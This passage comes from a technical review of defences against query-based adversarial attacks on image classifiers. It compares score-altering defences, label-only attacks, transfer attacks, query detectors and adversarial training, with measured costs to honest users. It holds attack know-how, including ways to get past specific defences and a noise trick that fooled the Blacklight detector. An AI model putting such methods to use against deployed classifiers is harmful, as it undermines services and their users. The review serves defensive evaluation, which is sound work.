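| Bandits, $\ell_2$ | 82.68% | 4.15% | 3.33% | 0.94% | 8.17% | 3.35% |
| BruSLeAttack | 79.78% | 51.77% | 66.78% | 38.59% | – | – |

On CIFAR-10, the Gradient Confusion Defense did best against every attack except Bandits with the $\ell_\infty$ budget. On the transformer, AAA-sine did better than it against SignHunter and both versions of Square Attack, and the seven-point gap for Square Attack with the $\ell_\infty$ budget is too large to be due to chance. Also on the transformer, Random Logit Scaling had the lowest attack success rate for Square Attack with the $\ell_2$ budget, 10.29%, but its 4.47% for Bandits was slightly worse than the Gradient Confusion Defense's 3.35%. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, AAA had the lowest success rate for Square Attack with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, 47.06%. The Gradient Confusion Defense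 had the lowest for SignHunter, 20.17%, slightly below Random Logit Scaling's 21.37%.

The limit of 1,000 queries probably makes the defence look stronger on the transformer than it is. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack's successes took only 11 queries on average, so most of them probably came from the stripes and first squares, and the search then stalled. On ViT-B/16, they took 257 queries with the $\ell_\infty$ budget and 456 with the $\ell_2$ budget. The second figure is close to the average of 500 that would result if successes were spread evenly over the run, so the attack would probably have succeeded on many more pictures with the 10,000 queries that other papers allow.

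### Adaptive tests with too few queries

Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers per candidate. The other, Pendulum, reversed direction after ten failures in a row.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.94% | 40.53% | 40.53% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.19% | 23.55% | 36.19% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.04% | 30.12% | 30.12% |

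Both adaptive attacks were weaker than the ordinary Square Attack they were meant to improve on, which had already succeeded on 33.83% of pictures against the same network and defence. The worst case is therefore at least 33.83%, which is higher than the figure in the last column that the paper presents as the worst case. The paper concludes that its defence is the most robust of the three, but 33.83% is only 2.4 points below the figure for Random Logit Scaling, a difference that chance could explain.

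The limit of 1,000 queries, which the paper gives for all attacks, seems to have applied when the attacker averaged ten answers per candidate. The Gradient Confusion Defense gives the same answer each time a query is repeated, so averaging changes none of the attacker's decisions. The attack's success rate still fell from 33.83% to 24.04%, which makes sense if the repeated queries counted towards the limit and left the attacker with 100 candidates instead of 1,000.

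Such a limit gives both attacks little chance to work. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries for each, and the same version of Pendulum used almost 3,000 on average against AAA-sine. Javeri and colleagues' comparison therefore probably understates how vulnerable all three defences are.

Neither attack suits this defence anyway, because its answers are not random and the measured slopes were mostly off to one side, not backwards.

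An attacker who knows the defence could compare logarithms of the returned probabilities instead. If the defended logits change from picture to picture as the original ones do, $\ln(\tilde p_1/\tilde p_k)$ changes by exactly as much as the true lead $z_1 - z_k$. The attacker could then follow the true slope by tracking one fixed rival class $k$, provided that the service doesn't round that class's probability to zero. If the approximation fails, this attack may fail too, but then the solver isn't controlling the gradient as intended. On ImageNet, the defender also only rescales 980 of the probabilities, all by the same factor, so their ratios are still those of the undefended network. Javeri and colleagues report no test of an attack that uses either leak.

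### Moving the picture deeper into its class

Bokobza and Mirsky (2024), in *Counter-Samples*, had already used the network's gradients for defence, but they changed the picture and left the scores alone. For each query, the defender adds a little Gaussian noise and then takes up to ten steps that make the picture fit its predicted label $\hat y$ better:

$$x^*_{t+1} = x^*_t - \alpha\,\nabla \mathcal L(x^*_t, \hat y)$$

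Here $\mathcal L$ is the loss used to train the network and $\alpha$ is the step size. The attacker receives the scores of the altered picture.

A simplified case, calculated here from the definition, shows how this can mislead a search. Take two classes, a logit margin that is linear in the picture, no noise and a single step. The shown margin is then

$$M_{\text{shown}} = M + c\,(1 - p_{\hat y}), \qquad c = \alpha\lVert\nabla M\rVert^2$$

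The less certain the network is, the further the step moves the picture. For $c = 10$, true margins of 4, 2, 1 and 0.2 appear as 4.2, 3.2, 3.7 and 4.7. An attacker who lowers the shown margin gets stuck at a true margin of about 2, much as with AAA. From there, switching to raising the shown margin would be enough to flip the label, because the shown margin keeps rising until the label flips. Bokobza and Mirsky did not test an attack that reverses direction.

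Against ordinary attacks, the defence did much better than input noise. With 10,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on 52.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 83.4% for the better of two noise defences. On ImageNet the figures were 48.1% and 75.9%. A single step worked nearly as well as ten. The journal version, *Counter-Samples* (2025), reports average attack failure rates of 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on ImageNet over ten attacks, but three of the ten use only the label, and Square Attack succeeded more often than the average attack, about half the time.

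Averaging can cancel added noise but doesn't remove the defender's steps, so it had little effect against this defence even though Bokobza and Mirsky multiplied the query limit by the number of repeats. With ten answers per picture, Square Attack succeeded on 51.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, about the same as without averaging. Against one of the noise defences, averaging raised the attack's success from 86.4% to 97.8%.

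On CIFAR-10, the success rate of NES rose from 23.6% to 53.5% when the attack steps were doubled, and to 79.6% when they were ten times as large. The last figure is slightly higher than the 78.5% for plain Gaussian noise, although Bokobza and Mirsky write that their method still outperforms the others. On ImageNet, doubling the steps raised the success rate from 34.2% to 61.7%, while tenfold steps lowered it to 24.1%. Bokobza and Mirsky consider the defence robust on ImageNet because of the result for tenfold steps, but an attacker would choose the size that works best. They did not vary the steps of Square Attack, the strongest attack in their comparison on CIFAR-10.

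### Making the gradients of different pictures alike

*Unifying Gradients to Improve Real-World Robustness for Deep Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposes UniG, a defence that tries to make the attacker infer a similar gradient for every picture. The aim is to push the attack towards a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works against many pictures but is weaker against any one of them than a pattern made for that picture.

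UniG multiplies each feature that enters the network's last layer by a number close to 1. For every batch of pictures, the defender starts from random multipliers and takes one optimisation step that reduces the differences between the pictures' feature gradients:

$$\min_A \sum_{i=1}^{b-1} \lVert A_i \circ h_i - A_{i+1}\circ h_{i+1} \rVert^2$$

Here, $b$ is the batch size, $h_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of image $i$, and $A_i$ contains that image's multipliers. The defender then clips the multipliers to between 0.5 and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, or between 0.9 and 1.1 on ImageNet.

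After 2,500 queries of Square Attack at a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network with UniG kept 77.80% accuracy, compared with 0.46% without a defence and 67.34% for an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, UniG was only slightly better than adversarial training (52.88% compared with 51.92%), and DENT, a defence that adjusts the network's parameters for each batch, kept 63.47%. But Wu and colleagues found that the scores DENT returned were almost all zeros and ones, so a score-based attacker effectively learns only the labels.

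UniG depends on batches, which is a problem because an attacker may send one picture at a time. To handle this, Wu and colleagues filled the batch with ten training pictures. Accuracy after 100 queries was then 72.24%, compared with 81.90% for batches of 256 and 65.04% for input noise. They give no result for single pictures at 2,500 queries.

Wu and colleagues' adaptive tests of UniG assume that the attacker doesn't know which defence is running. Chen and colleagues made the same double-blind argument for AAA, and the two papers share several authors. Enlarging the squares in Square Attack lowered the defended network's accuracy from 77.80% to 70.11%. Larger NES steps lowered it from 91.43% to 65.98%, and at two intermediate step sizes input noise protected the network slightly better than UniG did. Wu and colleagues also let attackers train a copy of the network from up to 30 million queries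 and attack the copy. With UniG, the network's accuracy was 85.20% against one copying method and 50.28% against another, compared with 65.00% and 21.95% without a defence.

None of these attackers averaged repeated answers. UniG draws new random multipliers for every query, and one optimisation step may not erase their influence, so averaging is an obvious attack to try. If the service processes an attacker's pictures together, the attacker could also choose the rest of the batch, for instance by filling it with copies of the same picture, whose gradients are already alike.

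## What do these defences cost honest users?

Some users need only the label, so a defence affects them only if it changes labels or delays answers. Others also rely on the confidence scores, which every defence covered here alters. The table compares these effects. Accuracy and calibration are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Score distortion is the average total change to the returned probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet images.

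| Defence | Accuracy change, points | Calibration error | Score distortion | Same picture sent twice | Extra running time | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0268 | 0 | Same answer | – | – |
| Input noise, 0.01 | −0.78 | 0.0302 | 0.11 | Label may change | Almost none | Input |
| Input noise, 0.02 | −3.44 | 0.0454 | – | Label may change | Almost none | Input |
| Feature noise | −0.64 | 0.0267 | – | Label may change | Almost none | Hidden layers |
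| Output noise | −0.44 | 0.0263 | 0.26 | Label may change | Almost none | Scores |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 0.0401 | 0.33 | Same label, new confidence | Almost none | Scores |
| AAA-sine | −0.1 | 0.0220 | 0.28 | Same answer | About 14% | Scores, labelled pictures |
| Dashed Line Defense | 0 | – | – | Same answer | Almost none | Scores |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 0 | – | 0.58 | Same answer | About 15% | Gradients |

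The calibration errors come from Dashtbani and colleagues, the distortion figures from Javeri and colleagues, and the accuracy changes from both. Neither group timed the defences marked "almost none", so those entries are based on how little arithmetic the defences add.

### Wrong and changing labels

The largest accuracy loss that Dashtbani and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 was 3.95 percentage points, for a WideResNet-28 with input noise of 0.02. Without a defence, that network mislabelled 3.8% of the pictures, so the noise roughly doubled its errors. The noise may have changed more than 3.95% of the labels, because it also corrects a few wrong ones by chance.

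Noise can change the label from one query to the next, so a customer who resubmits a picture to check a result may get a different answer, and nobody can reliably reproduce an earlier decision.

The defender can limit the loss of clean accuracy by choosing weaker noise. Nguyen and colleagues set this loss in advance, at about 1 or 2 points on ImageNet and 2 or 4 on CIFAR-10, and consider a large drop usually unacceptable in practice. Giving up more clean accuracy didn't always improve protection. With input noise on an ImageNet VGG19, losing a further 1.8 points raised accuracy after 10,000 Square Attack queries from 6.9% to 17.8%. With feature noise on a CIFAR-10 DeiT, losing a further 1.4 points lowered it from 67.9% to 66.1%.

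Defences that preserve the predicted label should not reduce accuracy. AAA came close to this, but Javeri and colleagues measured accuracy losses of 0.1 points on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 0.3 points on an ImageNet ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues had found gains of 0.06 points on both datasets. AAA finds its logits by approximate optimisation and sometimes aims for a margin close to zero, so a small error could swap the top two classes and change the predicted label.

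A defence can keep the top label and still change the order of the other classes, which matters to a customer who looks at the second or third suggestion. Random Logit Scaling and the Dashed Line Defense preserve the whole ranking. AAA's objective doesn't protect the order of the lower classes, and the Gradient Confusion Defense may promote a different runner-up by design.

### What calibration error measures

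Expected calibration error measures the mismatch between a network's confidence and how often it is right. The calculation starts by sorting $N$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_R$ according to their confidence. It then takes the gap between the share of correct labels and the average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{|B_r|}{N}\,\big|\operatorname{accuracy}(B_r) - \operatorname{confidence}(B_r)\big|$$

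Suppose a network labels 100 pictures. It is 95% confident about 80 of them and gets 72 (90%) right. It is 60% confident about the other 20 and gets 14 (70%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. Overconfidence in the first group and underconfidence in the second both add to the error.

In the 2026 tests on ResNet-18, AAA-sine lowered the calibration error from 0.0268 to 0.0220. Random Logit Scaling with the narrow range raised the error to 0.0401 on average. Input noise raised it to 0.0302 at a noise level of 0.01 and to 0.0454 at 0.02. Dashtbani and colleagues write that Random Logit Scaling increases the error less than input noise does, which is true only for the stronger noise.

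Over five runs, errors with the narrow range varied from 0.0331 to 0.0429. That spread is surprisingly wide for 10,000 pictures if each had its own random factor, so the test may have applied one factor to many pictures at once.

AAA improves calibration because it includes temperature scaling. The defender must first tune the temperature on labelled pictures, and Chen and colleagues used 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. Calibration error fell from 0.0352 to 0.0246 for their CIFAR-10 network and from 0.0542 to 0.0430 for an ImageNet WideResNet-50. But a defender can use temperature scaling without AAA, and the paper's main comparison doesn't include a network with temperature scaling alone, so the improvement doesn't show that AAA's false margins are harmless to calibration. In the paper's tests, calibration error generally rose when the margin was reversed more steeply, the confidence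 target had less weight, or the intervals were longer.

### A small average can hide a useless score

Random Logit Scaling with a range of 0.5 to 1,000 had an average calibration error of 0.0448 on a ResNet-18. The network labelled 95.53% of the test pictures correctly, so claiming 100% confidence for every picture would have given an error of 0.0447. The near match suggests that the defended network did almost exactly that. If so, users can learn almost nothing from its confidence scores about which 4.5% of the labels are wrong.

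A service that classified 95.53% of pictures correctly and reported 95.53% confidence for every picture would have a calibration error of zero, but its customers couldn't use those scores to tell clear pictures from doubtful ones.

This matters to anyone who uses confidence to decide when a person should take over. For example, a clinic might send scans to a classifier and refer every case below 90% confidence to a doctor. A scan with logits (5, 3, 1) has a confidence of 86.7%, so a doctor should see it. Under Random Logit Scaling, any factor above about 1.15 raises the confidence past 90%. This happens for 93% of the factors in the narrow range and more than 99.9% of those in the wide one, so the doctor would rarely see the scan.

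Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that distorted scores can harm uses such as medical decisions and the detection of unfamiliar inputs, which often show up as a small gap between the top two classes. For such uses they suggest additional calibration or a more careful choice of the factor's distribution. Additional calibration can correct the average confidence, but it can't restore differences between pictures whose scores the service has already rounded to 100%. Drawing the factor from a narrower range would preserve more of these differences but weaken the protection.

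A clinic could send each scan many times and combine the answers to recover the model's true confidence, but attackers do the same to undo the defence. Any method that recovers the true confidence for customers also works for attackers.

Fixed rules can mislead the clinic as well. This example uses the Dashed Line Defense's formulas and default settings, and assumes that only two classes have noticeable probability. A true margin of 5.8 appears as 5.86, and a true margin of 5.9 appears as 0.03. The network is 99.7% confident in both cases, but the clinic sees 99.7% for one scan and 51% for the other. The error sends an easy case to the doctor, which wastes time but is safer than missing a doubtful one. A second query wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the answer is always the same.

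### How far the scores move

Measuring how much a defence changes each answer avoids some weaknesses of calibration error. Dashtbani and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance between the original and defended probabilities for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. This distance is at most $\sqrt 2$ (about 1.414), which occurs when the defence changes certainty in one class to certainty in another.

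| Defence | Average distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.033 | 1.354 |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 0.087 | 1.413 |
| Feature noise | 0.028 | 1.19 |
| Output noise | 0.024 | 1.075 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.022 | 0.68 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.791 |

Input noise of 0.02 changed the network's output for at least one picture by almost the largest amount possible. Output noise gave a slightly lower calibration error than the undefended network, but it changed one output by 1.075, which is possible only if the top label changed or the probabilities shifted drastically.

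The largest distance for Random Logit Scaling is smaller because the label stays the same, but it is still a serious error. The maximum was 0.791 both for the widest range and for a range of 0.5 to 100, which suggests that the reported confidence had reached 100%. If so, a clinic would have been shown 100% confidence when the network's true confidence in that picture was at most about 37%.

Javeri and colleagues measured distortion on ImageNet by adding up the absolute changes to all the class probabilities. This sum can be at most 2, and half of it is the probability that moves from some classes to others.

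| Defence | Smallest change | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 1.03 |
| Output noise | 0.00 | 0.26 | 1.77 |
| AAA-sine | 0.00 | 0.28 | 1.60 |
| Random Logit Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 1.74 |
| Gradient Confusion Defense | 0.07 | 0.58 | 1.25 |

On average, the Gradient Confusion Defense moved 29 percentage points of probability between classes, about twice as much as AAA's 14. It changed every answer by at least 0.07, while each of the other defences left some answers almost unchanged. Its worst-case change was smaller than those of output noise, AAA and Random Logit Scaling.

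Random Logit Scaling with the narrow range had the lowest average distortion on CIFAR-10 but the second-highest on ImageNet. This may be partly because the two tests use different measures. It is also likely that scaling the logits barely changes the probabilities on CIFAR-10, where networks tend to assign almost all the probability to one class. ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so the probabilities are more spread out and scaling distorts them more. Dashtbani and colleagues' claim that their method minimises distortion therefore doesn't hold on ImageNet.

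### Why the average exceeds the limit

The Gradient Confusion Defense is supposed to keep the total change in the scores to at most 0.5, but the average change was 0.58. Javeri and colleagues don't explain this. The likely cause is that the defender rescales the scores to add up to 1 after the solver has applied the limit.

Suppose the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4) and the solver returns (0.6, 0). The total change is 0.4, which is within the limit. But these scores add up to 0.6, so the defender divides them by 0.6 and returns (1, 0), which raises the total change to 0.8.

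If no score is negative, rescaling can at most double the permitted change, from 0.5 to 1. This would account for the average change but not for the largest, 1.25. The final swap that restores the label can't explain it either, because it can't increase the distance. Negative scores, which the published constraint doesn't forbid, could push the change above 1, or the solver may have stopped before it met the limit. Whatever the cause, a customer can't treat 0.5 as a guarantee. A defender could enforce the limit by checking the final probabilities and moving them back towards the original ones where necessary.

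### Running time and access

Chen and colleagues found that AAA's 100 optimisation steps increased the time per picture on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28 by about 14%, from 1.016 to 1.163 milliseconds. With 20 steps, the increase was below 2%, and the calibration error was 0.0287 instead of 0.0253. They reported more than 700% extra computation for DENT, which adjusts the network itself.

These are averages over 10,000 pictures, which a graphics processor normally handles in batches. If a service processes one picture at a time, the 100 steps run one after another for that picture alone, so the relative delay could be much greater. Chen and colleagues suggest autonomous driving as an application, but Dashtbani and colleagues warn that the optimisation could be a problem there because a fast-moving car needs immediate predictions.

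Javeri and colleagues put the overhead of the Gradient Confusion Defense at about 15%, but did not publish the timings behind this figure. It looks too low, because computing the gradient of the margin requires a backward pass through the network, which usually takes at least as long as the prediction itself. The defence also needs further derivatives and a numerical solver for each answer.

Who can use a defence depends on the access it requires. A company that resells another firm's classifier can add noise to the pictures before forwarding them, or alter the scores that come back. It can even apply Random Logit Scaling, by raising each returned probability to the power $m$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Feature noise requires access to the hidden layers. The Gradient Confusion Defense requires gradients, so normally only someone who has the network's weights can run it.

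## What if the attacker ignores the scores, or the service withholds them?

Altering the scores only helps against an attacker who reads them. A decision-based attack relies only on the returned label, so it measures progress using the decision boundary, the surface in the space of pictures where the label changes.

### Walking along the boundary

HopSkipJump, an attack from 2020, is the usual example. The attacker starts from a picture that the network already labels wrongly, such as random noise or a photograph of something else. This picture differs too much from the original, so the attacker brings it closer while keeping the label wrong.

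The attacker first blends the two pictures half and half and checks the label. If the label is still wrong, the next blend is closer to the original, and otherwise it is closer to the starting picture. Each query halves the interval that contains the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures.

From the boundary point $x_b$, the attacker then takes $m$ small random steps $u_i$ of size $\delta$. With $s_i = 1$ if the label at $x_b + \delta u_i$ is wrong and $s_i = -1$ if it is the original one, the average

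$$\hat n = \frac1m \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i\,u_i$$

points roughly straight into the region of wrong labels. This is the gradient estimate of a score-based attack with each score difference reduced to its sign. The attacker moves a short way along $\hat n$ and then searches back towards the original, normally reaching the boundary at a closer point. The attack repeats these steps until the change fits the perturbation budget.

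The random steps are informative only near the boundary, because elsewhere they all return the same label. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* that this confines the search to a narrow region and makes it hard.

Every choice in this procedure depends only on labels. If a defence never changes the top label, the attacker gets the same replies as from the undefended network and reaches the same result after the same number of queries, whatever range of scaling factors, false curve or false gradient the defence uses.

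### Using distance as a score

RayS, also from 2020, is more efficient under the $\ell_\infty$ norm. It considers only directions $d$ that shift every colour value up or down by the same amount, and measures how far the picture must move in that direction before the label changes:

$$g(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + r\,d \text{ is wrong} \,\}, \qquad d \in \{-1, +1\}^n$$

The attack succeeds once the distance $g(d)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. The attacker uses this distance in place of the margin used in a score-based search, and lowers it by flipping the signs in one block of the picture at a time.

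Suppose the best distance so far is 0.12. The attacker flips a block and sends the picture at distance 0.12 in the new direction. If the returned label is correct, the flip hasn't helped, and the attacker rejects it after one query. If the label is wrong, the boundary is closer in the new direction, and a binary search finds the new distance, perhaps 0.09.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves this search with an attack called DPAttack. RayS starts by shifting every value upwards, whereas DPAttack builds its first pattern of signs from the picture's spatial frequencies, which takes no queries. It then flips whole stretches of equal sign, which RayS would split. The version in the table below also chooses the pattern's block size separately for each picture, which takes about 15 queries. The table shows success rates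 on 200 ImageNet pictures for a ResNet-50 at the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. ADBA is an earlier refinement of RayS that compares two directions at once.

| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
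| 3,000 | 23.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 100% |

With the budget of 3,000 queries, DPAttack needed 180 on average, and half of the pictures took no more than 39. Square Attack, with full access to undefended scores, averaged 74 queries for the same type of network and the same perturbation budget. In 2022, Chen and colleagues wrote that label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, while score-based attacks needed dozens. For untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the ratio between the DPAttack and Square Attack averages is now about 2.4, although they come from different papers and samples.

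HopSkipJump still fails on more than three quarters of the images after 3,000 queries, so a defence tested only against it would look much stronger than it is.

Label-only attacks still need many queries under the $\ell_2$ norm. Xu, Cheng and colleagues measured the average length of the change still needed after a given number of queries. On Inception-v4, HopSkipJump needed changes averaging 11.65 in length after 10,000 queries, while the usual budget is 5. The team's own attack, ARS-OPT, adds momentum to the search. Even its faster version, which searches at reduced resolution, needed about 8,000 queries to bring the average below 5.

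Targeted attacks are harder too. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a picture of the target class and alters it at random, by rotating, cropping or recolouring it or by adding noise. It then uses the signs of the differences between the altered picture and the one under attack as a direction to try. If one query in that direction doesn't return the target class, the attack makes a new random alteration and tries again. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.03, it reached the target class for 81.0% of pictures within 5,000 queries, compared with 51.8% for HopSkipJump. Successful attacks took 1,628 queries on average. On ImageNet it succeeded on only 40.2%, even with a budget of 0.2, four times the usual size. Giving the attacker 30 examples of the target class raised this to 77.4%.

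### A ceiling on label-preserving defences

An attacker can always discard the scores, so a label-preserving defence can never protect a picture better than a service that returns only labels. The attacker can therefore succeed at least as often as the best label-only attack does.

That minimum is far above the published results for these defences. In the original tests of Random Logit Scaling with the wide range on an ImageNet ResNet-50, NES was the most successful score-based attack, with 56.9% after 10,000 queries. DPAttack reaches 97.5% within 1,000 queries on the same type of network, and scaling the logits can't affect it. The gap is larger on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack succeeded on 21.6% of pictures for a VGG-16 with the same defence. Liu and colleagues report 98.5% within 1,000 queries for a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, a closely related network.

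The same reasoning applies to the Dashed Line Defense and, apart from rare optimisation errors, to AAA and the Gradient Confusion Defense. On these figures, they at best raise the average number of queries needed for an untargeted attack on a ResNet-50 from about 74 to about 180, which would cost 43 cents at 2.40 dollars per thousand queries. Such a defence could still be worthwhile against $\ell_2$ or targeted attacks, which need thousands of queries without scores, if it also withstood an informed score-based attacker.

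### Noise can change the label

Random noise affects a label-only attack by changing some of the returned labels. If a queried picture has a true margin of 0.05 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the label is wrong 31% of the time. One wrong label can send a binary search into the wrong half of the line. It can also make RayS record a distance that is too short and then reject later improvements, much as a score that is low by chance does in Square Attack.

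Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with SignFlip, a label-only attack that alternately shrinks the change and flips some of its signs at random.

| Network and defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under SignFlip |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | |
| No defence | 97.66% | 20.5% |
| AAA | 97.70% | 20.4% |
| Input noise | 93.52% | 85.5% |
| Feature noise | 92.10% | 82.5% |
| **VGG19** | | |
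| No defence | 96.28% | 6.4% |
| AAA | 96.30% | 5.7% |
| Input noise | 93.42% | 86.0% |
| Feature noise | 93.48% | 76.5% |

AAA makes almost no difference, as expected from the argument about labels. Both kinds of noise protect the networks well, but they reduce clean accuracy by between 2.8 and 5.6 points. On VGG19, input noise works better than feature noise, whereas feature noise worked much better against Square Attack.

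These figures probably overstate the protection. Nguyen and colleagues note that RayS was more effective than the score-based attacks even when a defence was in place, so success against SignFlip doesn't carry over to other label-only attacks. An attacker can also repeat a query and take the majority label. In the example above, nine repeats reduce the chance of a wrong answer from 31% to 11%. Nguyen and colleagues' main tests of averaging cover only score-based attacks, and Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack against adversarial training and a query detector but not against noise. It is therefore unknown how well noise withstands the best current label-only attack.

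### Borrowing another network

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes gradients on a substitute network they control, uses them to build an adversarial example, and sends it to the real service. The example often works there too because networks trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. The attack can take a single query to the service, and a label-preserving defence has no effect on the result.

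A good substitute model is hard to find. Nguyen and colleagues note that the attack's success varies greatly with how the substitute was trained. According to Qin and colleagues, most transfer attacks assume that it was trained on the same data as the target, which outsiders can rarely obtain. An attacker can instead train a copy on the service's own answers, but this takes many queries, and altered scores can make the copy worse, as Wu and colleagues found with UniG.

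A substitute can also guide a label-only search. In PARS-OPT, the second attack by Xu, Cheng and colleagues, the attacker computes a promising direction on each substitute and tests it on the target together with random directions. The attacker uses the target's labels to judge how useful each direction is, which limits the harm a poor substitute does to the search. The table shows the average $\ell_2$ length of the change to the image after 2,000 queries on ImageNet.

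| Target | No substitute | One substitute | Two substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 46.60 | 14.02 | 9.91 |
| Swin Transformer | 41.91 | 29.26 | 12.73 |

For Inception-v4, the first substitute was Inception-ResNet-v2, a closely related network, and it provided most of the gain. For the Swin Transformer, the first substitute was a ResNet-50, which helped much less. Adding ConViT, a transformer like the target, more than halved the remaining distance. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can use several public networks of different types.

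### Returning only the label

A service can remove the score signal by returning only the label. This is at least as safe as any label-preserving defence and needs no optimisation or secret settings. But honest customers also lose the confidence scores, so the clinic in the earlier example could no longer use them to send doubtful scans to a doctor. The service could instead return the label with a flag when confidence is below 90%. The flag would give an attacker one more boundary to search for, but much less information than a full set of scores.

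Score-altering defences are useful only for services that still return scores, and there is little evidence about how many do. Liu and colleagues write that commercial services intentionally suppress confidence scores because of privacy rules and the limits of mobile devices. Xu and colleagues say that cloud vision services and biometric systems often reveal only the final label. Both papers use these claims to motivate label-only attacks, but neither surveys the providers or covers language services. In at least one older case, a cloud vision service did return scores, which Ilyas and colleagues used to attack Google Cloud Vision in 2018. A defender therefore has to check whether the particular service returns scores, because without them Random Logit Scaling, AAA, the Dashed Line Defense and the Gradient Confusion Defense have nothing to alter.

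Withholding scores may not be enough for such services. Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services. With a budget of 0.05, it succeeded on 75% of pictures at Tencent, 90% at Baidu, and 100% at Imagga and Google, after about 20 queries on average. These rates are hard to compare with those on ImageNet because the services choose from many overlapping labels, so some attacks may have just replaced one suitable label with another.

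### Looking for runs of similar queries

Both score-based and label-only attacks send many nearly identical pictures, which a service can try to detect. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) describes three approaches. One converts each picture into a short list of features and compares it with those of earlier queries from the same account. Blacklight computes a set of hash fingerprints for each query and looks for earlier queries that share many of them. Boundary Detection flags accounts that send many pictures close to the decision boundary, but by then the attacker is probably close to success.

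The first two can raise false alarms when an honest customer submits similar pictures, such as consecutive stills from a security camera. Qin and colleagues add that an attacker can leave long gaps between queries, which forces the service to store and search a long history.

Liu and colleagues tested Blacklight on a ViT-B/32 transformer with at most 100 queries per picture, counting every detected attack as a failure. Blacklight detected HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA every time, after 2 to 9 queries on average. It also detected the block-choosing version of DPAttack on 76.5% of pictures. But when the attackers added a little random noise to each query, the detection rate fell to zero and the attack succeeded on 43% of pictures.

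In principle, a defence that forces the attacker to send more queries should help a detector. Averaging is especially easy to spot because the attacker sends exactly the same picture repeatedly, although they could vary each copy slightly. But a label-preserving defence doesn't force a label-only attacker to send any extra queries, so only noise could help the detector against one. The Blacklight test stopped at 100 queries, and the attacker's trick may not work over the thousands that a targeted attack needs.

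### Adversarial training, with and without noise

Adversarial training is the only one of these options that tries to remove adversarial examples, so it also works against label-only attacks. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% of images against an adversarially trained WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and 48.5% against one on ImageNet. The success rate of the targeted attack by Yuan and colleagues fell from 81.0% to 5.7% on CIFAR-10.

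A defender can also combine adversarial training with noise. Adversarially trained networks tolerate more noise than ordinary ones, so Qin and colleagues could add input noise of 0.05 at query time. They tuned the attacks as in their fine-tuning tests. The table gives attack success rates, converted from their failure rates.

| Network and defence | Clean accuracy | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits | NES |
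|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 89.48% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 37.7% | 19.3% |
| With input noise, 0.05 | 87.40% | 27.0% | 26.3% | 10.9% | 15.8% |
| **ResNet-50, ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Adversarial training | 61.60% | 84.1% | 71.1% | 58.4% | 27.6% |
| With input noise, 0.05 | 58.15% | 61.4% | 36.8% | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Noise reduced the success rate of Square Attack by about 23 points on both datasets. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination lost 2.1 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on ImageNet, although Qin and colleagues say that it maintains clean accuracy. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet was almost 17 points below the ordinary network's 74.90%.

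Nguyen and colleagues found an even larger gain with feature noise on a small CIFAR-10 network. After 1,000 queries of Square Attack, accuracy was 32.5% with adversarial training, 37.6% with feature noise and 77.8% with both. A likely reason is that adversarial training leaves fewer adversarial examples to find, so the attacker needs a more precise search, which the noise prevents. Both sets of tests used score-based attacks, so they don't show how much noise adds to adversarial training when the attacker uses only labels.

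## How far can the published robustness figures be trusted?

The robustness figures for these defences measure how often attacks failed. An attack may fail because the defence is strong or because the attack doesn't suit it, and the success rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Designing an attack for the defence

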